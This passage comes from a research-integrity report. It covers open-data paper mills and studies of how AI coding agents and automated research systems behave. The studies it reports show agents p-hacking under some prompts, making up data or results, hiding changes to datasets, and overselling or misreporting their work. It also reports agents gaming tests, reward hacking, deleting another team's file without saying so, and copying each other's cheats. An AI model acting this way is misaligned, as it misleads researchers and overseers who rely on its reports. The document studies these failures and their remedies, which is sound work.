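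Checklists are a milder measure. In 2025, the *Journal of Global Health* introduced one for papers that use open data, requiring authors to explain five aspects of their analysis. Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes works with public data, says in NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* that such lists take a lot of time but lead to good work. That time burdens Chunara much more than it burdens a mill. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that a language model can write the required explanations too.

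Another option is to restrict access to the data. Suchak and colleagues recommend that data providers give each user a traceable number, and Spick and colleagues favour approved access combined with preregistration. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which runs NHANES, has declined to restrict access. Its response to the surge (NCHS, 2026) cites a federal law that makes government data public by default, and leaves the integrity of the analyses to authors and journals. Access controls also have a mixed record. Three of the nine datasets that Spick and colleagues flagged already have them. The Chinese ageing survey CHARLS requires an application, the intensive-care database MIMIC requires credentials and TriNetX requires an institutional licence, yet the number of papers on each at least doubled in three years. Closing the data would also make fraud harder to detect. *Safeguarding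 Open Science from exploitative practices* (Maupin, Spick and Geifman, 2025) calls the problem circular, since open data allows others to audit a study but also supplies the material for mass-produced ones.

In *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) propose making low-value papers harder to publish. They suggest, among other measures, that journals employ their own statisticians, reject formulaic papers before review with a standard letter, and warn each other about sudden spikes in submissions. They also want institutions to stop rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. As long as those rewards remain, Byrne and Stender expect authors and mills to exhaust one dataset and move on to the next.

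## Do AI agents p-hack when they analyse data?

The NHANES papers show only the analyses their authors published, so nobody can tell how many others the authors tried. AI agents are easier to study. A researcher can give an agent the same data and question many times, change one sentence of the instructions, and log every model the agent fits. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026 and found that agents p-hack under some instructions and hardly at all under others. Two of the teams, using data from the same survey, disagree about whether telling an agent what to believe is enough to bias it.

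### Refusals and rewording

In February 2026, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues published *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent). The agents refused open requests to p-hack but complied with reworded ones. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarises this study and a similar one, reporting that ordinary prompts and prompts that only hinted at a preferred direction moved the estimates modestly, while only explicit prompting inflated them.

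Wording has a similar effect on requests for outright misconduct. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) gave eight models requests to do something improper, then rewrote the requests as questions about whether doing it would be acceptable. Refusals rose from 52% to 88%. The models still recognised over 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so when they helped with the original requests, they could probably tell something was wrong. Refusals were also 7 percentage points less common when the output would be factually correct but misleading because of what it left out. P-hacked results can mislead in this way, as the Beatles experiment showed.

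Models differ in how firmly they refuse to help with bad research. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models, all of which could be used to commit academic fraud or help with junk science. Anthropic's Claude models resisted repeated requests best, and xAI's Grok and early versions of OpenAI's GPT did worst.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Meta runs an agent that helps its staff interpret A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. One user asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result. Another said that the result would be significant without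 a certain date, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. Daley and colleagues don't say how common such sessions were. Meta had designed the agent so that ordinary, tested code computes every number it reports. This prevents made-up figures but not p-hacking, because the agent still chooses which figures to ask for.

### Opposite beliefs, same data

Miao and colleagues didn't ask their agents to p-hack. They started from an earlier study in which human teams used the same international survey to test whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Teams that opposed immigration tended to find that it lowers support, while teams that favoured it tended to find that it raises support. Among the 42 teams with a clear stance, the two camps' average estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population.

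To see whether agents would split in the same way, Miao and colleagues gave Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, one of two opposing beliefs about a research question. For the question of whether immigration undermines support for welfare, the prompt described either a scientist who thinks it does and wants much tougher immigration laws, or one who thinks it does not and wants much looser laws. Both versions ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, then picked one of the 100 as its main finding. The other three questions were whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Twenty agents per belief worked on each question, producing 160 reports in total.

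On immigration, the two groups of agents reported average estimates that differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. Agents with opposing beliefs also diverged on the other three questions. The results were similar when Miao and colleagues replaced Claude Code with Codex, running GPT-5.4.

The researchers also reran the immigration question after randomly reassigning the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which breaks any link between immigration and attitudes. The agents still disagreed in the direction of their assigned beliefs, with a gap of 0.008. Analysis choices alone can therefore produce about two-fifths of the original gap, even when there is no real effect to find. The rest may depend on real patterns in the data that a motivated analyst can exploit.

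Most of the reports looked sound to reviewers. An AI reviewer running GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the results above include only those. Miao and colleagues also sent 40 reports to people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields, who did not know that an AI had produced them. Three people judged each report, and a majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a typical paper's methods section, and could fail a report only for an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy.

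We can't tell much from these pass rates about how well the AI reviewer can spot a bad analysis. It agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time. The human reviewers often disagreed with each other. But the AI reviewer passed reports from both sides at similar rates, so there's no sign that one side did sloppier work.

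Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, including all 100 specifications. A researcher could run the analysis once with each belief for less than $4, keep the more convenient report, and probably get it past a reviewer.

### Exploration bias and selection bias

Because Miao and colleagues logged every specification, they could see when the agents' results diverged. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened over the next nine rounds, then widened again when each agent picked its final specification.

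Exploration bias means trying analyses that tend to give the favoured answer. Selection bias means reporting an analysis that is more favourable than the typical one tried. (Statisticians also use "selection bias" for unrepresentative samples, which is a separate problem.) Miao and colleagues measured exploration bias as how much the gap grew from round 1 to round 10, and selection bias as how much further it grew from the round 10 average to the final choice. Both biases contributed substantially on every question.

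In the immigration analyses, the exploration bias came partly from how the agents measured immigration. Defensible measures included the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) and the flow (net arrivals). After adjusting for other choices, Miao and colleagues found that using a flow measure multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 5.3, while using a stock measure cut them by 89%. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using flows were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents. Given only the choices behind two specifications, one with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, an algorithm could tell which was which 92% of the time.

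In one example from the agents' written reasoning, two agents with opposing beliefs ran almost the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result, so it decided to add country fixed effects, which remove stable differences between countries. Many economists would approve of that step. But across all the logged specifications, country fixed effects made positive estimates slightly less likely. The agent evidently did not know in advance which choices would help its side. It may not have needed to, because it could see the results of each round before designing the next.

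A researcher can remove selection bias by reporting every specification an agent tried, or their average, but exploration bias remains because the set of specifications the agent tried is already skewed toward one result. Miao and colleagues therefore pool specifications from agents with different beliefs and propose a statistic, the m-value, that measures how extreme a reported result is within that pool.

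### Asking for a finding when there is none

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" without giving them a belief to defend. If the agents had chosen their tests before seeing the data, about 5% of the reported results would have been significant. Across four frontier agents, the actual share ranged from 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

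For comparison, a researcher who ran 15 independent tests on pure noise and reported the best one would have a significant result about 54% of the time. Reaching 88% would take about 41 tests, and reaching 98% would take about 76. Simmons and colleagues' imaginary psychologist, who used all four freedoms at once, reached 60.7%.

The request invites a search, so these rates don't apply to an agent asked to run one specified regression. They also don't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone. But people do make requests like this, and the best answer would have been that these datasets contain no compelling finding.

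The agents sometimes tried to correct for their own searching by applying multiplicity corrections, as Suchak and colleagues did for the 28 depression papers. Gunsilius and colleagues show that these corrections do not fix the problem, because the agents chose which tests to correct for after looking at the data.

Suppose an agent looks at 100 independent relationships in pure noise, keeps the five that seem most promising, and tests those formally. It corrects for five tests by lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. But the smallest of the original 100 p-values will be among the five, and the chance that it falls below 0.01 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Correcting for all 100 would lower the threshold to 0.0005 and bring the chance of a false positive back to about 5%. In practice, nobody knows how many relationships to correct for, because an agent may rule one out after glancing at a chart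 or a table of averages, without running a test that it could count. The agent's report will still mention a multiplicity correction, which could make readers trust it more than they should.

On real data, the agents were less consistent. Gunsilius and colleagues reran them on random parts of a dataset to see whether they chose the same analysis more often when it happened to look significant. They also base a proposed p-value correction on these reruns. In one test, they gave the agents data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled on the same specification each time. In an application to immigration and welfare support, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis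 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents strongly favoured significant results while claiming that they had not, so an agent's own account is poor evidence of how it searched.

### When the estimates stay the same and the verdict changes

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) also used the immigration survey in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, and their results are more reassuring in one respect. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each under three prompts. In every run, the agent wrote a research plan, analysed the data and wrote a conclusion about whether immigration reduces support for social policy.

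One prompt began by telling the agent it was a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support and therefore favours tougher immigration laws. This had no detectable effect on the estimates. The average for both agents moved slightly away from the stated belief, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs concluding in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases small enough to be due to chance.

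Another prompt asked for p-hacking in polite terms, telling the agent to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, again within the margin of error. But it concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. For Codex, the number of such runs rose from 3 to 5.

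Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. Under the ordinary prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as declaring the hypothesis supported if at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. Under the p-hacking prompt, only 8 of 20 did, and Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule.

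That can't be the whole explanation. With 18 supportive verdicts in total, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have supported the hypothesis too. Under the ordinary prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. So writing down a rule did not prevent supportive verdicts in the later runs. In three of the runs the agent loosened its standard, and in one of these it described a p-value of 0.10 as its largest negative estimate. Only 2 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10, which suggests Claude Code often ignored the rules it had written.

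The instruction to find evidence that immigration reduces support may have affected Codex's choices more than it seems. Codex's share of significant positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues read this as a sign that the instruction did not steer its choices, but dropping positive results is one way to comply with the instruction. The difference could also be chance.

Human researchers' conclusions don't follow strictly from their estimates either. In the original study of 73 human teams, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Nobody has given human teams the same p-hacking instruction, so it is unclear whether they would resist it better than Claude Code did.

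Agents can also make up results when a prompt pushes them towards a published finding. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested prompts that nudged agents towards confirming the paper they were reproducing. Claude Code's accuracy stayed about the same, at 94.1% compared with 93.4% without the nudge, and Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. But both agents also abandoned correct judgements that an analysis could not be completed and used numbers from the paper to make up plausible results, which the accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

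### Do agents make research more uniform?

If thousands of researchers use the same two or three agents, they may all analyse data the same way. This could be useful if it removed arbitrary differences between studies. It could also produce correlated errors, meaning errors that occur together because the studies share data, models or assumptions. Agreement among ten such studies would then be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones.

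Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that agents do not converge on one standard analysis. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. No agent's model matched a human team's model on all 174 recorded choices.

An agent can fit many models and still approach the question in only a few ways. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared models in pairs using the Jaccard similarity, which is the share of all the choices in either model that appear in both. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical models. The median was about 0.45 for two human models and about the same for two Claude Code models, but 0.70 for two Codex models. Codex models were therefore typically much more alike than human ones, even though each run started with no memory of the others.

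The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled people. The median similarity was 0.55 between a Claude Code model and a Codex model, 0.45 between Codex and human models, and 0.38 between Claude Code and human models. Switching to another company's agent therefore provides less independence than one might hope.

The agents varied some choices more than people did and others less. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published paper, compared with a quarter of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams also included Eastern Europe, but only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's did. If the relationship is different in Eastern Europe, nearly all the agents would have missed it. But every agent planned to compare alternative sources of immigration data, and none of the human teams mentioned this in their plans.

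Claude Code also included the stock and the flow of immigrants together in its main specifications, which none of the 342 human models did. This suggests that one popular agent could spread a method few people have examined through a field, whereas the usual worry is that agents will copy the most common human method.

The comparison covers one question and two agents, with identical instructions throughout. Real users would write different prompts, which should make the results more varied. But in Miao and colleagues' experiment, agents with opposing beliefs started with nearly identical results, so different prompts may add less variety than expected, at least when the agent does not revise its analysis many times.

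### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as a check | Hold a strong belief, fit 100 specifications, pick one | Estimates moved towards the belief |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, stated belief | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Hold a strong belief, then plan, analyse and conclude | No detectable change |
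| Alizadeh and colleagues, instruction to find support | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Select the results closest to the hypothesis | Estimates barely moved; Claude Code's verdicts flipped |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and two others | Report one compelling finding from data with no effects | Significant 54% to 98% of the time |

Prompt wording probably explains much of the disagreement. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief in one sentence at the start. Miao and colleagues wrote a paragraph, which also described the agent as approaching empirical analysis from that perspective and trusting its own judgement about which findings are credible. They then began every round by telling the agent to recall its perspective. They say that stating a belief was enough to produce the divergence, but the repeated reminders could plausibly have driven much of the exploration bias,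 which grew from round to round. Rerunning the experiment without the reminders would be an easy way to test this.

The two teams also measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the single estimate that each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which excludes selection bias by design. Alizadeh and colleagues compared an anti-immigration belief with no belief, while Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap. Still, a large exploration bias would have shown up in Alizadeh and colleagues' averages, and none did.

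Freedom to search matters too, but it does not seem to be enough by itself to bias the results. In a study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code fitted 53 models per run without drifting towards the stated belief. The strongest biases appeared when an agent had many options, a reason to prefer some results, and a requirement to report just one result. Narrowing the options made little difference in a test by Miao and colleagues. The gap was similar when they fixed the measures of immigration and welfare support in advance, though the agents could still choose the countries, years, control variables and statistical method.

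The ranking of models changes with the test, so the remaining differences may not mean that some models are more honest than others. Claude Code followed the instruction to find support, while Codex mostly did not. But when Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding, Claude Opus 5.5 reported fewer false positives than GPT-6.1-Sol. Claude models also did best at refusing fraud. The tests used different models as well as different tasks, so either could explain the reversal, and good behaviour on one test is a weak guide to behaviour on another.

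The studies also don't show that newer models p-hack less. The most recent models in the table produced false positives at very high rates, but they were also given the prompt that most encouraged a search, so these results don't establish a trend in either direction. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the right method from its willingness to report what that method shows. Better models should be better at finding the right method, but Claude Code's flipped verdicts look like a failure of willingness, since its estimates hardly changed.

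Gunsilius and colleagues cite Queen and Zou's argument that findings about how particular models behave soon go out of date. Studies published by July 2026 covered Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and by November newer models had replaced them at the frontier. The specific rates, such as 54% or 90%, may be wrong for the agents researchers use now. The statistical problem lasts longer, because it affects any agent that looks at the results before choosing what to report.

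## What goes wrong when an AI system runs a whole study?

The agents in the p-hacking experiments received a dataset and a question. An end-to-end system chooses both itself, as well as the measure of success and the results that go into the paper, so it has more ways to go wrong. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where a computer can run the experiments from start to finish.

### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

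The best-known system of this kind is The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe in *Nature*. Several of them work for the company Sakana AI. The system is a program that calls several language models in turn. Its more autonomous version works like this:

1. A model proposes research directions, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. The system searches an index of published papers and discards ideas that look too much like existing work.
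2. A model writes code and runs it. If the code crashes or the charts look wrong, the system tries to repair that attempt. Otherwise it tries to improve on it, so the attempts form a branching tree.
3. A model compares the attempts on their performance, the course of training and the quality of their charts. The most promising one becomes the starting point for the next stage. There are four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove parts of the method to see which ones matter.
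4. A model writes the paper, searches for references and revises the text and figures.
5. An "Automated Reviewer" writes five reviews of the finished PDF and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

The process takes between a few hours and just over 15 hours. The system reruns some experiments with different random seeds, which protects against some lucky results. Lu and colleagues call these reruns replications, but the reruns use the same datasets as the original experiments.

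The Automated Reviewer is more lenient than its headline accuracy suggests. On papers submitted to a leading conference in 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy still matched theirs because it rejected far fewer of the papers that the conference had accepted.

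Lu and colleagues use the reviewer's scores to show that papers get better with newer models and longer searches. Longer searches probably do lead to better experiments, but they also produce more lucky results to choose from, and a reviewer that sees only the PDF can't easily tell a better experiment from a lucky result.

### What the peer-review test showed

With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a top machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

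A system built on 2025 models could write, without human editing, a paper that reviewers found good enough for a workshop. The test is much weaker evidence of how often it can do this. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, at least one of three papers would get in 97% of the time. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

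Acceptance is also weak evidence that a paper is correct. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that reviewers at NeurIPS, another top conference, need not check every line. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, the results suggested that repeating the review process would lead to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among The AI Scientist's common failures, and these are hard to spot without reading the code.

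### Four ways to get a misleading result

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory under controlled conditions. The AI Scientist v2 is the public release of the more autonomous version. Agent Laboratory takes a research idea from a person and does the literature review, experiments and write-up, with as much or as little human feedback as the user wants.

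Luo and colleagues needed a task that no model could have seen in training, so they invented one. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row passes. For example, a row might pass only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers made the data, they knew what an honest result would look like.

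Their first experiment tested whether the systems choose easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods). They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled the order and asked the systems to choose four. The systems saw only each dataset's name and best previous score, which was higher for the easier datasets.

Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard datasets. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, which a random choice would do about once in 4,845 tries. The figure was still 80% when Luo and colleagues removed the previous scores. The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the scores. Without them, it spread its choices almost evenly over five levels of difficulty, with 18% in the easiest. That share rose to 47% when the scores were included. Choosing easy datasets would make its accuracy look high,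 although a high previous score is also harder to beat.

An AI system may train on the test data and then report a score it could never get on new data, a problem called data leakage. To test for this, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. With 20% of the labels wrong, even a method that has learned the rule perfectly can score only about 80%. A score well above that means the system has seen the test labels or didn't use the test set it was given.

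Neither system looked at the labels, but both sometimes changed the data. In 20 runs, Agent Laboratory once used only part of the dataset and once generated its own, and disclosed neither in the paper. The AI Scientist v2 took a subset or made up new data in five of its 20 runs, and its papers did not always mention the change. Three of those five runs reported 100% accuracy and a fourth reported 97%, when the ceiling was 70% or 80%. Agent Laboratory's method also performed poorly in seven runs, scoring below 54% on a task where guessing gets 50%.

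To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. They then mislabelled some test rows that had all four shapes, which lowers the shape score more than the colour score, or did the same with colours. A dishonest researcher would report whichever score came out higher.

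Which scores Agent Laboratory reported mostly depended on the order in which the instructions mentioned them. When the instructions mentioned the shape score first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape score was the less flattering one. When they mentioned the colour score first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported both scores in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and used some other measure. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system.

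The clearest failure was selecting results after seeing the test scores. In machine learning, researchers are supposed to choose between methods using training and validation data, and to use the test set once, at the end. Luo and colleagues picked five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. In each set, the candidate that did best in training and validation also did best on the test. They then made a second version in which they reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions.

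| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems changed their choices, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate about half the time. Real candidates rarely disagree this much, so the damage will usually be smaller. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the system tests each on 1,000 examples. If their errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on average. With 50 methods, the average excess rises to about 2.8 points, and many machine learning papers claim improvements no larger than that.

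Shah presented these findings in May 2026 at a research integrity conference in Vancouver. According to a summary of the *Science* report in Library Learning Space (2026), he said that both systems had made up data and p-hacked, and that finding this out took a lot of sleuthing. The reason given in Agent Laboratory's logs for making up data was faster training or prototyping. Researchers often test their code on synthetic data, which is fine if they disclose it in the paper. Without that disclosure, readers are misled just as badly as by deliberate fabrication. When Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor only the final papers, it did about as well as guessing at telling flawed projects from sound ones.

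### Do newer agents do better?

The models in those two systems are now well out of date. Kirgis and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, in a general-purpose agent. They gave it the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was trained on. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

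The human reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had handled all the engineering and run hundreds of experiments, but it gave up on its best ideas after quick tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. In one run, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other, it tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats, and it finished with more than half its budget unused.

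The agent reported its work much more honestly than the older systems did. Kirgis and colleagues went through its code and model calls and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented any experiments. It began with marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them, and in one case it ran the test that overturned its own main result. Its typical error was to present a weak negative result as a real finding, which can lead other researchers to abandon a good idea. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but a repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

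Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had a worse experience with slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he writes that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. He asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", in which a language model learns that A is B but can't infer that B is A, and Opus often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. When he asked such agents directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

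Greenblatt also saw outright cheating, in well over half of attempts on some kinds of very hard task. Some write-ups were misleading enough to fool other AI agents. He found that runs look better when they cheat and overstate their results, even though they achieve less. This is a serious problem for any system that generates many attempts and keeps the most impressive one, as The AI Scientist does.

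These are one person's impressions, and Greenblatt says he uses agents in unusual ways, on very difficult tasks with little supervision. He hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a clear, deliberate lie. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

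More systematic figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that each model went through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The figures for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

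| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These results don't contradict Greenblatt's, because Gray Swan used ordinary tasks and he used very hard ones. Even the low rates can add up over a long project. If a study had 50 tasks with similar opportunities to cheat, and the chances were independent, an agent with a 4.1% rate would cheat at least once in 88% of such studies. An agent with a 0.8% rate would do so in 33%.

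### How cheating spreads between agents

The chances may not be independent, because agents that work together can copy each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

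Among agents running GPT-5.6-Luna, 7% cheated when working alone and 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted also raised cheating, from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

Many agents copied the cheat even after it was caught. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated. Agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, most agents ignored a single warning.

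The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem mainly within the same conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be an easy precaution.

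Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

In research, the closest equivalent to Vaid's shared record is a folder of code and results that many agents build on. Shortcuts probably spread less through published papers, at least when the papers don't disclose them, because other agents can't copy a method they can't see.

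### Invention, carelessness and reward hacking

The failures in this section have at least three different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Invention means reporting data, references or work that doesn't exist. The best remedy is to check each claim against a record, for example, to confirm that the experiment used the dataset named in the task, that the cited paper exists, and that the code for each reported step ran. Ordinary software can do much of this checking, even when nobody knows why the agent made something up.

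Careless errors don't reliably make the result look better. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets whether or not it could see the previous scores, and reported the shape score even when it was lower. Such a system needs more precise instructions, a more capable model, or someone to check its choices, and telling it not to cheat would be useless. The weak experiments that Kirgis and colleagues describe were mostly careless too, although some of their collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

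When a system is reward hacking, its behaviour depends on the score. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets only when it could see the previous scores, and both systems' choices changed when Luo and colleagues reversed the test results. A more capable model might get better at reward hacking. The remedy is to change what the system can see or what it is rewarded for, for example by withholding the test set until it has made its final choice. The designers of both systems had given the selection step access to the test scores, so they were at least partly at fault.

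Luo and colleagues could tell carelessness from reward hacking because they changed the incentive and held everything else constant. This is harder with a single run, though the agent's written reasoning can help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the researcher Kunvar Thaman that 72% of reward hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, often one that presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. More than a quarter therefore include no rationale, and a plausible one may convince a reader that the exploit was legitimate.

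### From coding tasks to research

Most measurements of cheating come from programming, where an automatic test determines whether the agent has succeeded. Some machine learning research is very similar, because a single test score determines which method wins. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark for such research that records whether an agent tampers with the code that computes the score or reads the test data during training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, which an agent could also take in a laboratory analysis. A model that often cheats on these tasks will probably also cheat in research that works the same way.

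A low cheating rate is much less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and never in Vaid's test with an accepted cheat in view. Yet when Gunsilius and colleagues asked the same model for a compelling finding in data with no real effects, it reported a significant result 54% of the time. This broke no explicit rule, and a test for cheating would not have counted it. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied was also honest, but its papers were still unsound.

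Coding tests may also miss the situations where agents behave worst. Greenblatt found that agents oversold their work most often on large tasks that a program can't easily check, and much of research consists of such tasks. In April 2026, he estimated a roughly 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about whether the work is good.

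## Does automation raise the share of false findings, or lower it?

AI agents reduce the work needed both to produce a positive finding and to check one. If production grows faster than checking, or if the checks are poor, a larger share of published findings will be false. If agents mostly check findings that nobody had time to check, the share could fall.

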